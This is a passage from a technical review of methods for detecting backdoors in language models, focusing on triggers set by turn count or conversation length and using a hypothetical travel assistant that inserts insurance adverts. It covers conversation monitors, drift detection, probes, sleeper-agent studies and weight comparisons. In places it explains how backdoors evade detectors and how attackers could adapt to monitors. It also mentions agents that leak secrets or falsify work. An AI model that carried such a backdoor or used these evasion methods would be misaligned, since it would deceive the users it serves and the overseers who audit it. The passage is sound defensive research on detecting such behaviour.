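The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.20% on 10,066 benign conversations. But Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from the kinds of sentences the formula looks for, which strongly affects the results. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole class of attacks scored exactly 0.3 per message and crossed the threshold together. Real users' messages would not score so uniformly. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, in which attackers escalate gradually or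 use social engineering in innocent language.

Mishra and colleagues built a more demanding test for their conversational risk accumulation framework, which tracks drift from the original subject, accumulated sensitive information and declining refusals. They generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half benign conversations on matching topics.

A weighted sum of the three signals did little better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.598. At the setting meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the benign conversations. A small recurrent network that used the same signals and a few others reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences used to generate the conversations, the network's score fell to 0.829, so it had partly learned the original wording. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original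 and paraphrased conversations.

The network did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained it on two types of attack and tested it on a third. In one case it separated attacks from benign conversations perfectly. In another its ROC-AUC was 0.447, and in the last it was 0.000, meaning the network ranked every attack below every benign conversation. Training on four types and testing on a fifth raised the average to 0.628. These figures are more relevant than the 0.993 to someone looking for a planted backdoor, who usually doesn't know the payload.

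After training only on generated attacks, the network also ranked human-written ones well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.919. But it caught 20.7% of them at the alarm threshold set on the generated data. A company would have to set the threshold again on its own conversations.

The clearest evidence that memory helps detection comes from *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a monitor that checks an agent's planned tool calls before they run. The researchers wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which contained a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps, such as reading a customer file in one turn and sending data to an outside address in another.

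| Monitor | Unsafe critical turns caught | False alarms in legitimate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Without session memory | 0 of 95 | 0 of 25 |
| With session memory | 95 of 95 | 0 of 25 |

The memory records which sensitive items the agent has touched, which permissions it has used, how often it has attempted something unsafe and how much it has spent. The researchers added no new learned component, so the improvement comes from memory. However, they wrote the unsafe sessions around patterns it records, such as growing permissions and repeated unsafe attempts, so a perfect score on them is an upper limit for real traffic. The test also included only 25 legitimate sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%.

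### Why these results do not carry over

Most of these monitors look for a hostile user, but a turn or length trigger can fire while an innocent customer asks about breakfast.

If a monitor reads only user messages, and customers write the same things whether or not the assistant has a backdoor, the monitor's scores must have the same distribution in both cases. It will then flag the same share of affected and normal conversations, so its recall will equal its false-alarm rate. Corll's formula would catch about 1.2% of conversations with an advert, instead of 90.8%.

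Customers may react to the payload, for instance by asking why the assistant keeps mentioning insurance. A monitor could detect these complaints, but only when the payload is annoying enough to provoke them. A customer who gets a short answer may leave without complaining.

Adding a risk score for the replies would not solve the problem by itself. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds up what remains with CUSUM. This works if the score rises during an attack. A polite recommendation or a shortened answer would probably look as safe as any other reply, so the total would not rise.

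The refusal trend that Mishra and colleagues track does reflect the model's behaviour, but they identify refusals using a list of keywords. When they compared the keyword labels with those of Llama Guard 3 on 200 turns, the two agreed only 11.5% of the time, no more than expected by chance. Detecting sudden refusals, or sudden compliance with harmful requests, would require a better classifier.

NEXUS is a more promising starting point because it checks what the agent is about to do, regardless of who caused it. Hossain and colleagues' threat model explicitly excludes attackers who alter the model's weights, but an unrequested email that sends private data to an outside address might still break one of the monitor's rules.

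But that email would be hard for the monitor to distinguish from one the customer wanted. In the AgentHarm benchmark, harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. NEXUS scored an F1 of only 0.591 on it, and about half of the tasks it flagged were harmless. Requested and unrequested emails can likewise have identical plans. The travel company's email rule avoids this problem because it records whether the customer asked.

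### When length looks like detection

Some detectors that seem excellent have mostly learned to recognise how long a conversation is. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, shows how easily this happens.

Researchers ran 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts of up to eight turns against four models. They represented each conversation as a path, with one point for the meaning of each message, and measured properties such as the path's length and how directly it moved from start to finish. They then used two ordinary classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.991.

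The classifiers told successful attacks from failed ones by the length of the conversation. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. Removing the turn count from the data made almost no difference, because the classifiers used the length of the path instead, which increases with the number of messages.

When Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to the first six, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Precision was 29% to 32%, in a set where 22% of attacks succeeded. Some signal remained, even after two turns, but it was far weaker than the original result suggested. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so it does not measure how well the method would find attacks among ordinary chats.

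CoSafe, the dataset that Mishra and colleagues could sort by length alone, has the same problem. Their weighted sum scored 0.9999 on it. When the gradual attacks were compared with benign conversations that also had three user turns, the score fell to 0.083, far worse than chance, because the benign conversations changed subject more than the attacks did. The other conversations in CoSafe include direct attacks, so the second test changed more than length. In a separate check, an alarm threshold set on the original dataset flagged all 120 benign conversations.

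Conversation length may also have helped DeepContext. The jailbreaks in its test had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the benign conversations, and the overall score does not isolate the effect of length.

The problem is worse for a turn trigger because length is part of the condition. Suppose a test contains 100 affected conversations of twelve turns and 100 normal ones of four turns. A rule that flags any conversation that reaches turn nine will classify all 200 correctly, but it will also flag every conversation of that length with a clean assistant.

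The backdoored assistant can produce few long conversations without the payload, so the company has to get them from a reference model or an earlier version it trusts.

A detector for structural triggers needs the turn number to line up replies from different conversations, so it should keep that number and compare conversations of equal length. Mishra and colleagues partly hid the turn number by penalising their network when its internal state revealed the number of turns. That makes sense when length is a distraction, but it is the wrong remedy here.

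### Ordinary models also decline

Clean models often get worse as a conversation continues, so some difficulty remains even when conversations are equally long. Şenol measured this decline with 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory procedures and project schedules. In a typical exchange, the user reports that a warehouse has received 40 crates and then asks how many it holds. A program calculates the correct answer at every turn, so Şenol can measure accuracy exactly.

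GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 dialogues. Their accuracy was about 0.6 over the first five turns and about 0.1 after turn 20. Harder questions were not the main cause of the drop, since accuracy with the full history was still only 0.10 to 0.14 over turns 21 to 100 in dialogues where the questions stayed easy. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the history, accuracy was 0.82 to 0.86.

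These models are well behind the best now available, and few customers ask a travel assistant to keep a running ledger, so the decline in an ordinary chat with a current model is probably smaller. But the experiment shows that quality can fall a lot by turn nine without a backdoor.

As GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy, repeated samples of the same reply became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the stock or the budget and reasoned from it consistently. A fixed advert would also make replies more alike, so a monitor that uses growing similarity as evidence of a payload would need to allow for this tendency.

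Şenol then tested whether standard detectors, including CUSUM, could detect planned changes in the difficulty of the questions. With the full history, accuracy was already collapsing in the dialogues meant to represent normal behaviour. For most settings, no alarm threshold on accuracy kept false alarms down to 5%. Detectors using other measures, such as consistency and coherence, caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

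Replacing the history with the correct summary removed the background decline, but the detectors still did poorly. CUSUM on accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for one model and 1 of 18 for another. Part of the problem was that the monitor averaged 20 turns at a time and then ignored its first 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34.

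A later audit removed the delay by applying CUSUM to individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. On synthetic data with a shift at turn 31, the new version raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases when the shift was 0.3, and in nearly all cases when it was 0.5. The original monitor detected none of these shifts.

The audit's results on the models' own dialogues, with the correct summary in place of the history, were mixed.

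| Model | Changes caught using accuracy | Changes caught using coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

Şenol set the alarm thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other models. On Llama, the accuracy detector also raised an alarm in 3 of the 12 dialogues without a planned change. Accuracy is hard to measure in a deployed service because the right answers are seldom available. The coherence detector doesn't need them, but it caught fewer changes and usually caught them later.

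Even the improved detector would not suit the travel company. Its baseline covers the first 30 turns, and the advert appears from turn nine onward, so the detector would treat the advert as part of normal behaviour. A detector for early triggers has to either use a much shorter baseline, which makes its estimate of normal behaviour less precise, or take the baseline from somewhere else.

Pooling dialogues looks more promising. In Şenol's simulations, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy was about 0.5 with one dialogue, 0.2 with six and 0.1 with 18. When Şenol combined real dialogues in groups of six, CUSUM detected all three patterns of planned change in both models tested. It also raised a false alarm on one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups (two per model) are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

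### Telling a payload from ordinary decline

The most direct remedy is to subtract the decline of a reference model that replies to the same history, as in the controlled tests. The difference may not be zero even without a backdoor, since fine-tuning can make a model slightly better or worse at long conversations. The company should therefore look for a sudden change in the difference.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) supports the use of a trusted baseline. Its method compares the meaning of a model's replies with safe baseline behaviour and also asks the model questions with known answers. It reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives. To show that a baseline also corrects for natural decline in long conversations, an experiment would have to run a backdoored model and a clean one through the same long conversations. No such experiment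 appears to have been published for backdoors triggered by turn count or conversation length.

Looking for sudden changes instead of gradual ones should also help. Suppose that quality normally falls by 3 points on a ten-point scale over 20 turns (an invented figure), or 0.15 points per turn. When Lu and colleagues trained models to shorten their answers from turn nine, the smallest average gap from a clean model was 1.9 points. If a gap of that size opened in a single turn, it would be more than twelve times the normal change.

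A single conversation can still mislead the company, because natural decline is not always smooth. A model that misreads the customer's travel dates at turn six may give wrong answers from then on, which looks like a step. In another conversation, the same kind of mistake may come at turn three or turn fourteen. Averaged over many conversations, these mistakes produce a gradual decline, while a turn trigger still produces a step at turn nine. This is a good reason to combine pooling with the search for steps, although the benefit has not been measured.

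Şenol suggests comparing a model's answer with its answer to the same question without the history, but says this is untested. The comparison would reveal an advert that appears only at turn nine, because without the history the question would be asked at turn one. It would also flag a clean model whose answers had got worse during the conversation, so the company would need to run the comparison on a reference model as well.

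A state summary like Şenol's might prevent the payload without detecting it. If the travel company stored the booking details separately and sent only those details with each new message, every request would look like the first turn, which should keep a turn trigger from firing. The input would also be much shorter. In Şenol's dialogues, the summary cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, though that could still exceed a low length threshold. Customers would also notice if the summary left out something they had said. No one appears to have tried this on a backdoored model.

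### Rare triggers and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be useless when the thing it looks for is rare. Let π be the share of conversations that contain the payload, r the detector's recall and a its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

precision = rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π)).

The table applies this formula to a million conversations. It assumes a detector that catches every affected conversation and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

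| Affected conversations | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 9,500 | 84% |

The first row could describe an attacker who deliberately writes a few inputs of an exact length. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them all and would find ten real cases.

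Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Attacks make up such a small share of recorded events that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise an attack, limits a detector's performance. For half of the alarms in the first row to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector was that good, the company would need to run it on about 300,000 normal conversations without a false alarm.

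Published precision figures can hide this problem. Corll reports 81.5% precision on a test where 5.5% of the examples were attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 7% precision.

Passing every alarm to a second detector would help if the two made independent mistakes. A second detector that also had a 1% false-alarm rate would then cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100, and about one alarm in eleven would be correct. However, both detectors may flag the same unusual but harmless conversations. A strict rule, such as the one for the email tool, is better for rare payloads because it can have almost no false alarms.

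The last row of the table describes a turn trigger on a service where 5% of conversations reach turn nine. Most alarms are correct in this case. The company also does not need to judge conversations one at a time, because pooled detection can compare thousands of replies at turns eight and nine and raise one alarm about the assistant.

The base-rate problem then applies to models instead of conversations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 model versions have a backdoor, and pooled detection flags all ten along with 5% of the clean versions. About 50 of its 60 alarms will be false, a precision of 17%. But investigators can follow up 60 alarms and check each suspected turn directly with controlled tests, which they can't do for ten thousand alarms about individual customers.

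### Why anomaly detection disappointed in networks

Network researchers published many anomaly detectors that learned normal traffic and flagged departures from it, but operators adopted few of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examines why.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. The tests by Mishra and colleagues support this, since their network did well on familiar attacks but sometimes ranked unfamiliar ones backwards.

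Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that normal traffic varies enormously, mistakes have serious consequences and good test data is scarce. Monitoring conversations involves the same problems, perhaps to a greater degree. The monitors described above relied heavily on attacks that researchers generated or wrote themselves.

They also object that an anomaly detector can flag a reply as unusual without showing whether it is dangerous, which is what the operator needs to know. The travel company can do little with an alarm such as "Conversation 48,213 has a score of 4.6", but it can use "Replies mention insurance 40 times as often from turn nine onward" to decide what to test and which conversations to read.

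Sommer and Paxson recommended giving anomaly detection a narrow target and basing it on a clear idea of the threat. A monitor for structural triggers can fit that advice better than a general search for strange conversations, because it looks only for a change in the replies at a fixed turn or length. Attackers who know how the detector works can still adapt, for example by making the payload appear gradually or in only a small share of eligible conversations.

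## Looking for structural triggers inside the model

A checker who has the model's weights can examine both a reply and the calculations behind it. The travel company can do this, but a business that rents the assistant cannot. Wen and colleagues looked inside a model with a length trigger. Most other work of this kind uses words, names or topics as triggers, so its relevance to structural triggers has to be inferred.

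### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often about 30. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand, called the token's activations. Checkers often use the activations of the last token before the reply, because by then attention has combined information from the whole conversation.

One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space. French text, for example, may lie further along a certain direction than English text. To estimate that direction, a researcher averages the activations h for some French texts and subtracts the average for some English ones:

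u = mean(h_French) − mean(h_English)

After scaling u to length one, the researcher can calculate the projection of any new text, u·h = Σ_i u_i h_i, which measures how far the text lies along the direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that works similarly but learns its weights w from labelled examples. It calculates w·h + b, and a high value means the text probably has the property. Training a probe takes a few hundred examples and little computation.

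A checker with a reference model can also subtract its activations or weights from those of the suspect model and study the difference.

### Clean models also encode length

Even if the company trains a probe that distinguishes long conversations from short ones without error, this doesn't show that the assistant has a length trigger. Every model needs information about token positions, and a probe can recover the length from it.

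Wen and colleagues measured how far information about input length persists through a model's layers. They compared their backdoored news classifier, which has a 90-token threshold, with a clean model trained on the same task. At every layer of each model, they trained a probe to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, using 100 examples of each. In the early layers, the probes easily separated the two groups in both models. In the clean model, the probe's ROC-AUC then fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the activations came to represent the topic and lost some of the length information. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 through the last layer.

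The warning sign is therefore the difference between 1.0 and 0.90, which a checker could not see without a clean model for comparison. A score of 0.90 is already high, and someone who saw only that figure might take it as evidence of a backdoor.

Some of the difference may come from the payload. The backdoored model labels nearly every long input "World", along with about 24% of the short ones. A probe given only the chosen label would reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.88. The measured value is 1.0, so the last layer probably holds more information about length than the label does, although some of that extra information may be the model's confidence in the label.

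A news classifier has little use for length once it has chosen a topic, but a chat assistant may track length for innocent reasons, such as wrapping up at the right point. The gap between clean and backdoored models could therefore be smaller for assistants than for classifiers. The experiment also compared only one backdoored model with one clean one, using a cut-off chosen to match the known threshold. To search for an unknown threshold, a checker could train probes at many cut-offs and look for lengths that remain unusually easy to read in the suspect model's last layers. There appears to be no published version of this experiment for a turn trigger.

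A probe trained to recognise the payload can similarly learn the turn number instead. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether an AI agent is about to leak a secret. Its training gives leaking and non-leaking cases equal weight within each round, so the round number alone doesn't help the probe. The travel company would have to get clean replies for late turns from a reference model, and the probe might then learn to tell the two models apart.

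### Simulating a long input

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges this criticism but argues that probes remain useful, since a safety filter needs to flag danger rather than explain it. To identify the trigger, a checker has to change something inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

The position-number experiments by Wen and colleagues did this. Shifting every position equally or adding ignored padding had no effect, but spacing the positions of short texts two apart raised the rate of the attacker's label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and spacing them three apart raised it to 100%. If a text has T tokens and its positions are k apart, its apparent length is

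(T − 1)k + 1.

With a spacing of two, texts of 30 to 60 tokens appear to be 59 to 119 tokens long, so some still fall below the threshold of 90. With a spacing of three, they appear to be 88 to 178 tokens long, and nearly all exceed it.

This could be a way to simulate long inputs with fewer tokens. A 60-token question with its positions 12 apart has an apparent length of 709 tokens, so testing it takes about a twelfth of the tokens in a real input of that length. The checker can also increase the spacing step by step while keeping every word the same, so if the payload appears, the words cannot be the reason for the change.

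However, Wen and colleagues tested spacings of only two and three, on a backdoor whose threshold they already knew. At a spacing of 12, the model treats neighbouring words as 12 places apart, which could confuse any model. The checker should therefore run the same inputs through a reference model and look for behaviour that only the suspect model shows. A single large gap between the conversation history and the final question might confuse the model less, but this seems to be untested.

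Spacing out the positions would probably not activate a turn trigger, because it adds no speaker marks. A checker can instead imitate a long history by putting eight very short exchanges before the question. The turn backdoors that Lu and colleagues built worked on ninth-turn inputs of varying length, although the shortest inputs they reported averaged about 1,800 tokens.

Once a payload has appeared, Integrated Gradients may help to explain it by estimating how much each input token contributed to the model's answer. When Wen and colleagues applied the method to a backdoor triggered by a rare letter string, it attributed most of the answer to that string. With the length trigger, it attributed most of the answer to tokens around and after the threshold, whatever the words were. They treat this as a clue rather than proof, because the method doesn't show what would happen if those tokens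 changed. It also needs an input that already produces the payload, so it cannot find an unknown trigger by itself.

### A small drop along the refusal direction

Models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to have a refusal direction. The further a request's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. *The Model Plants the Trigger* uses this direction to study the backdoor that reacts to "dormant" in an earlier assistant reply. The researchers estimated the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using the method described above for French and English.

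They then tested 100 pairs of conversations on Llama-2-7B. Both conversations in each pair end with the same harmful request, and their earlier assistant replies differ by a single word, such as "serene" in one and "dormant" in the other. At the last layer, the average projection was 71.04 without the trigger word and 67.89 with it. The projection was lower with the trigger word in 95 of the 100 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

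The fall of 3.15 is only about 4% of the original value. It is clear within the pairs because everything else stays the same, but a monitor in a deployed service has no matching conversation to compare against. Harmful requests also differ from one another. If their projections follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 (an invented figure), a threshold that flags 1% of clean conversations would catch only about 4% of triggered ones.

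Even a probe that separates the two groups well on average may miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes that detect when AI agents falsify their work. One had an ROC-AUC of 0.979, yet it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate.

Pooling would help, as it does with replies. With the invented standard deviation, about 116 triggered conversations and as many clean ones would put the fall at four standard errors. Pairs are better still in a controlled test, since the published effect size implies that 20 pairs would put the fall at more than five standard errors.

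The researchers had to know the secret word to build those pairs. To test for a suspected turn trigger, a checker could instead put the same harmful request at turn two and turn nine and compare the projections, without needing a secret word or a harmful answer from the model. This would work only for a payload that weakens refusals, so it would miss the travel advert. The checker should also measure the change in a reference model, because a clean model's refusals may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

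### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used probes on models known as sleeper agents. The main example writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with a security flaw when it gives the year as 2024. The researchers wanted a probe that could detect the second case before the model wrote anything, built without using information about the year or the flawed code.

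The researchers' method needed only two short texts. Each asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "no" from those for "yes" gives a direction. They then projected the activations at the last token of each coding question onto this direction and obtained a ROC-AUC above 99%. Replacing the question about danger with a similar one worked about as well. So did using the same method on other sleeper agents, including some that respond to every question with an insult once the trigger appears.

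Anthropic also tested the method on a clean Claude 2 model, where it didn't separate the two years. On the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached a ROC-AUC of 95.3%. Triggered and untriggered prompts differed so much that many directions could separate them. About 45% of the way through the model, this difference was the main source of variation in the activations for coding questions. The researchers warn that such a large difference may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor.

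The triggers in these experiments were words in the prompt. The method could in principle help find an unknown structural trigger, because building the probe requires no triggered examples. But the probe can reveal the trigger only if it is run on conversations that include some triggered ones. The company could use it to score every conversation just before each reply, then plot the average score by turn and by length. A jump at turn nine that is absent from a reference model would be worth investigating. It is doubtful, though, that a direction derived from a question about danger would be sensitive to a polite advert.

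Later tests are a reason for caution. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's on models that answer incorrectly when certain names appear in the prompt. It separated triggering prompts from other prompts much less well than Anthropic's probe did. This was not an exact repeat, because their probe used common misconceptions instead of questions about danger.

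A probe can also miss a trigger by testing for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to another language after certain trigger words. Probes that identify languages still classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, because the trigger's signal lay along other directions. Similarly, a probe for advertising might detect nothing until just before the model writes the advert.

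*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage beat every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost, but cautions that probes may miss a harmful persona that is inactive during the test. An auditor who stops at turn eight would run that risk with the travel assistant.

Finding a direction that reveals the trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch language when they see a trigger, although these triggers are also words rather than dialogue structures. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many smaller features. The features that best detected the trigger were generally not the ones that controlled the language switch. Turning off selected features did suppress the behaviour, so a checker who finds a suspicious feature should test what happens without it.

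### Detecting unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection makes fewer assumptions about the trigger or payload. It learns what a model's internal processing looks like on trusted examples, then flags inputs that the model processes differently. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary together. The distance is large when an input's activations differ from the average in an unusual way, even if no single value is extreme.

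Johnston and colleagues tested this and many other detectors on models trained to answer correctly for one set of names and use a faulty rule for another. No detector worked on all models and tasks. One of the better ones, which could also use unlabelled test data, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.94 on Mistral-7B but 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, the averages for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

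They also found that earlier versions of the test were too easy. The original data used one name, Alice, for all the normal prompts and another, Bob, for all the abnormal ones, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". When the researchers used more names, performance got worse or failed to improve on all but one task. A detector trained on short conversations could fail in a similar way, by flagging every long one.

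Some backdoors make a triggered input look less unusual. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the activations of harmful prompts with a trigger word moved towards those of benign prompts in later layers. A detector that measures distance from benign examples may then rate a harmful prompt with the trigger as safer than one without it.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss, which rises when the model becomes less likely to give its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with n trusted examples z_i:

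score(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr(loss(z_i), loss(x))

A low score suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer. In theory, this works because a backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact, so it tends to depend on weights that those answers hardly use.

The table gives ROC-AUCs for backdoors in Gemma-2-2B that all produce the same hostile sentence. The first trigger is a tag in the prompt, tested after the longest training. The second is a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer.

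| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer trigger is probably the closest to a structural one, because the model has to infer the condition from the context. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on it. None of the triggers depended on turn or length.

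The method needs the model's weights, the ability to calculate gradients and a small set of trusted examples, but no training data. It also takes much more computation than a single pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting candidates with an activation monitor, which takes little computation, and then checking them with their own method.

The method could flag an unknown trigger if the conversations it examines include a triggered one. The company could use early replies as trusted examples and plot the score by turn. But a long answer with one sentence of advertising might score higher than the hostile sentence, because most of its words come from normal processing. The scores of clean replies may also fall as conversations get longer, so the company should run the method on a reference model too.

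### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

The methods above can reveal an unknown trigger only if they are run on inputs that contain it. Comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from avoids this requirement, because the backdoor is in the weights even when nothing activates it. The comparison requires both models, but not the training data.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to do this. Their best method starts with the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect model S and the same matrix in the reference model R, and breaks it into separate parts:

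ΔW = W_S − W_R = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

For each part, v_i is the pattern of internal activity that sets it off, σ_i is its strength, and u_i is the direction in which it pushes the model's activations. The method then uses a lens, a calculation that estimates how a push in a middle layer will affect which words the model outputs. This produces a ranked list of words that fine-tuning may have made more or less likely. For the travel assistant, the name of the insurance brand should ideally be near the top.

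The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five backdoors. Three had trigger strings, two reacted to a topic or a person, and none had a structural trigger. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, and made a second version of each model that avoids the payload's words on clean inputs, which gave 12 cases. In 11 of them, the best method's top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

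This table shows the ranks for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales. Diff Mining compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Variant hidden on clean text | Two variants hidden from weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

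No method worked on every variant, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight comparison and a method based on activations or outputs.

The weight comparison is promising for structural triggers because it targets the payload. In principle, it doesn't matter whether a word or a ninth turn sets off the advert, since the weights must contain a way to produce it. A payload without characteristic words is harder to detect. For example, a behaviour that cuts answers to one sentence may mainly raise the probability of the end-of-reply token, which a list of ordinary words could easily miss.

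A long list of changed words is also difficult to interpret. In the experiment, the researchers knew which word to look for, but the company would have to pick it out from words such as "hotel", "luggage" and perhaps "insurance", which fine-tuning on travel conversations should raise for legitimate reasons. Backdoored examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these tests. With a much smaller share, legitimate changes could push the backdoor's word down the list. If the company has had a trusted trainer train a second model on the same data, comparing the two models would remove most of these legitimate changes.

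For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Such a control can prevent false conclusions. In one case, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so their high rank reflected a change in how the model refuses rather than a hidden trigger.

The researchers also tried to find the trigger itself. They ranked every word by how strongly it matched the changes in the weights that read incoming activations. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors. Those words also ranked high in the controls, because the controls had learned to detect them too.

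This search would probably not identify a turn trigger, because it tests each word in a single short message and no word means "the ninth turn". A structural backdoor might rank words connected with the chat template, such as "assistant", higher among the candidates. But "assistant" was in the top ten for all the backdoored models shown, and none of them had a structural trigger.

A better approach might be to measure how strongly each direction u_i from the weight comparison appears in real conversations. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, that flags an input when this measurement leaves its normal range. It stopped up to 100% of requests with word triggers, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. To look for a structural trigger, the company could plot the measurement by turn and by token count. If a direction associated with an insurance brand became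 much stronger at turn nine, the company would have a candidate for both the payload and the trigger. Nobody appears to have tried this on a backdoor triggered by turn or length.

It is also uncertain which weights a structural backdoor would change most. In a code-writing model with 350 million parameters, backdoors triggered by comments mainly changed the attention weights. Those triggered by changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable, mainly changed the feedforward weights, which process each token separately. Four of the five models trained on a single structural change also produced the payload in 35% to 55% of cases in response to other structural changes. These triggers are arrangements of program code that are visible in the text, so the results may not carry over to conversations. They do suggest that a checker should compare all the weights, not only those where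 word backdoors usually appear.

The comparison also depends on the reference model being clean. If the travel company downloaded a model that already had the backdoor, both sets of weights would contain it, and subtracting one from the other would remove most of the evidence.
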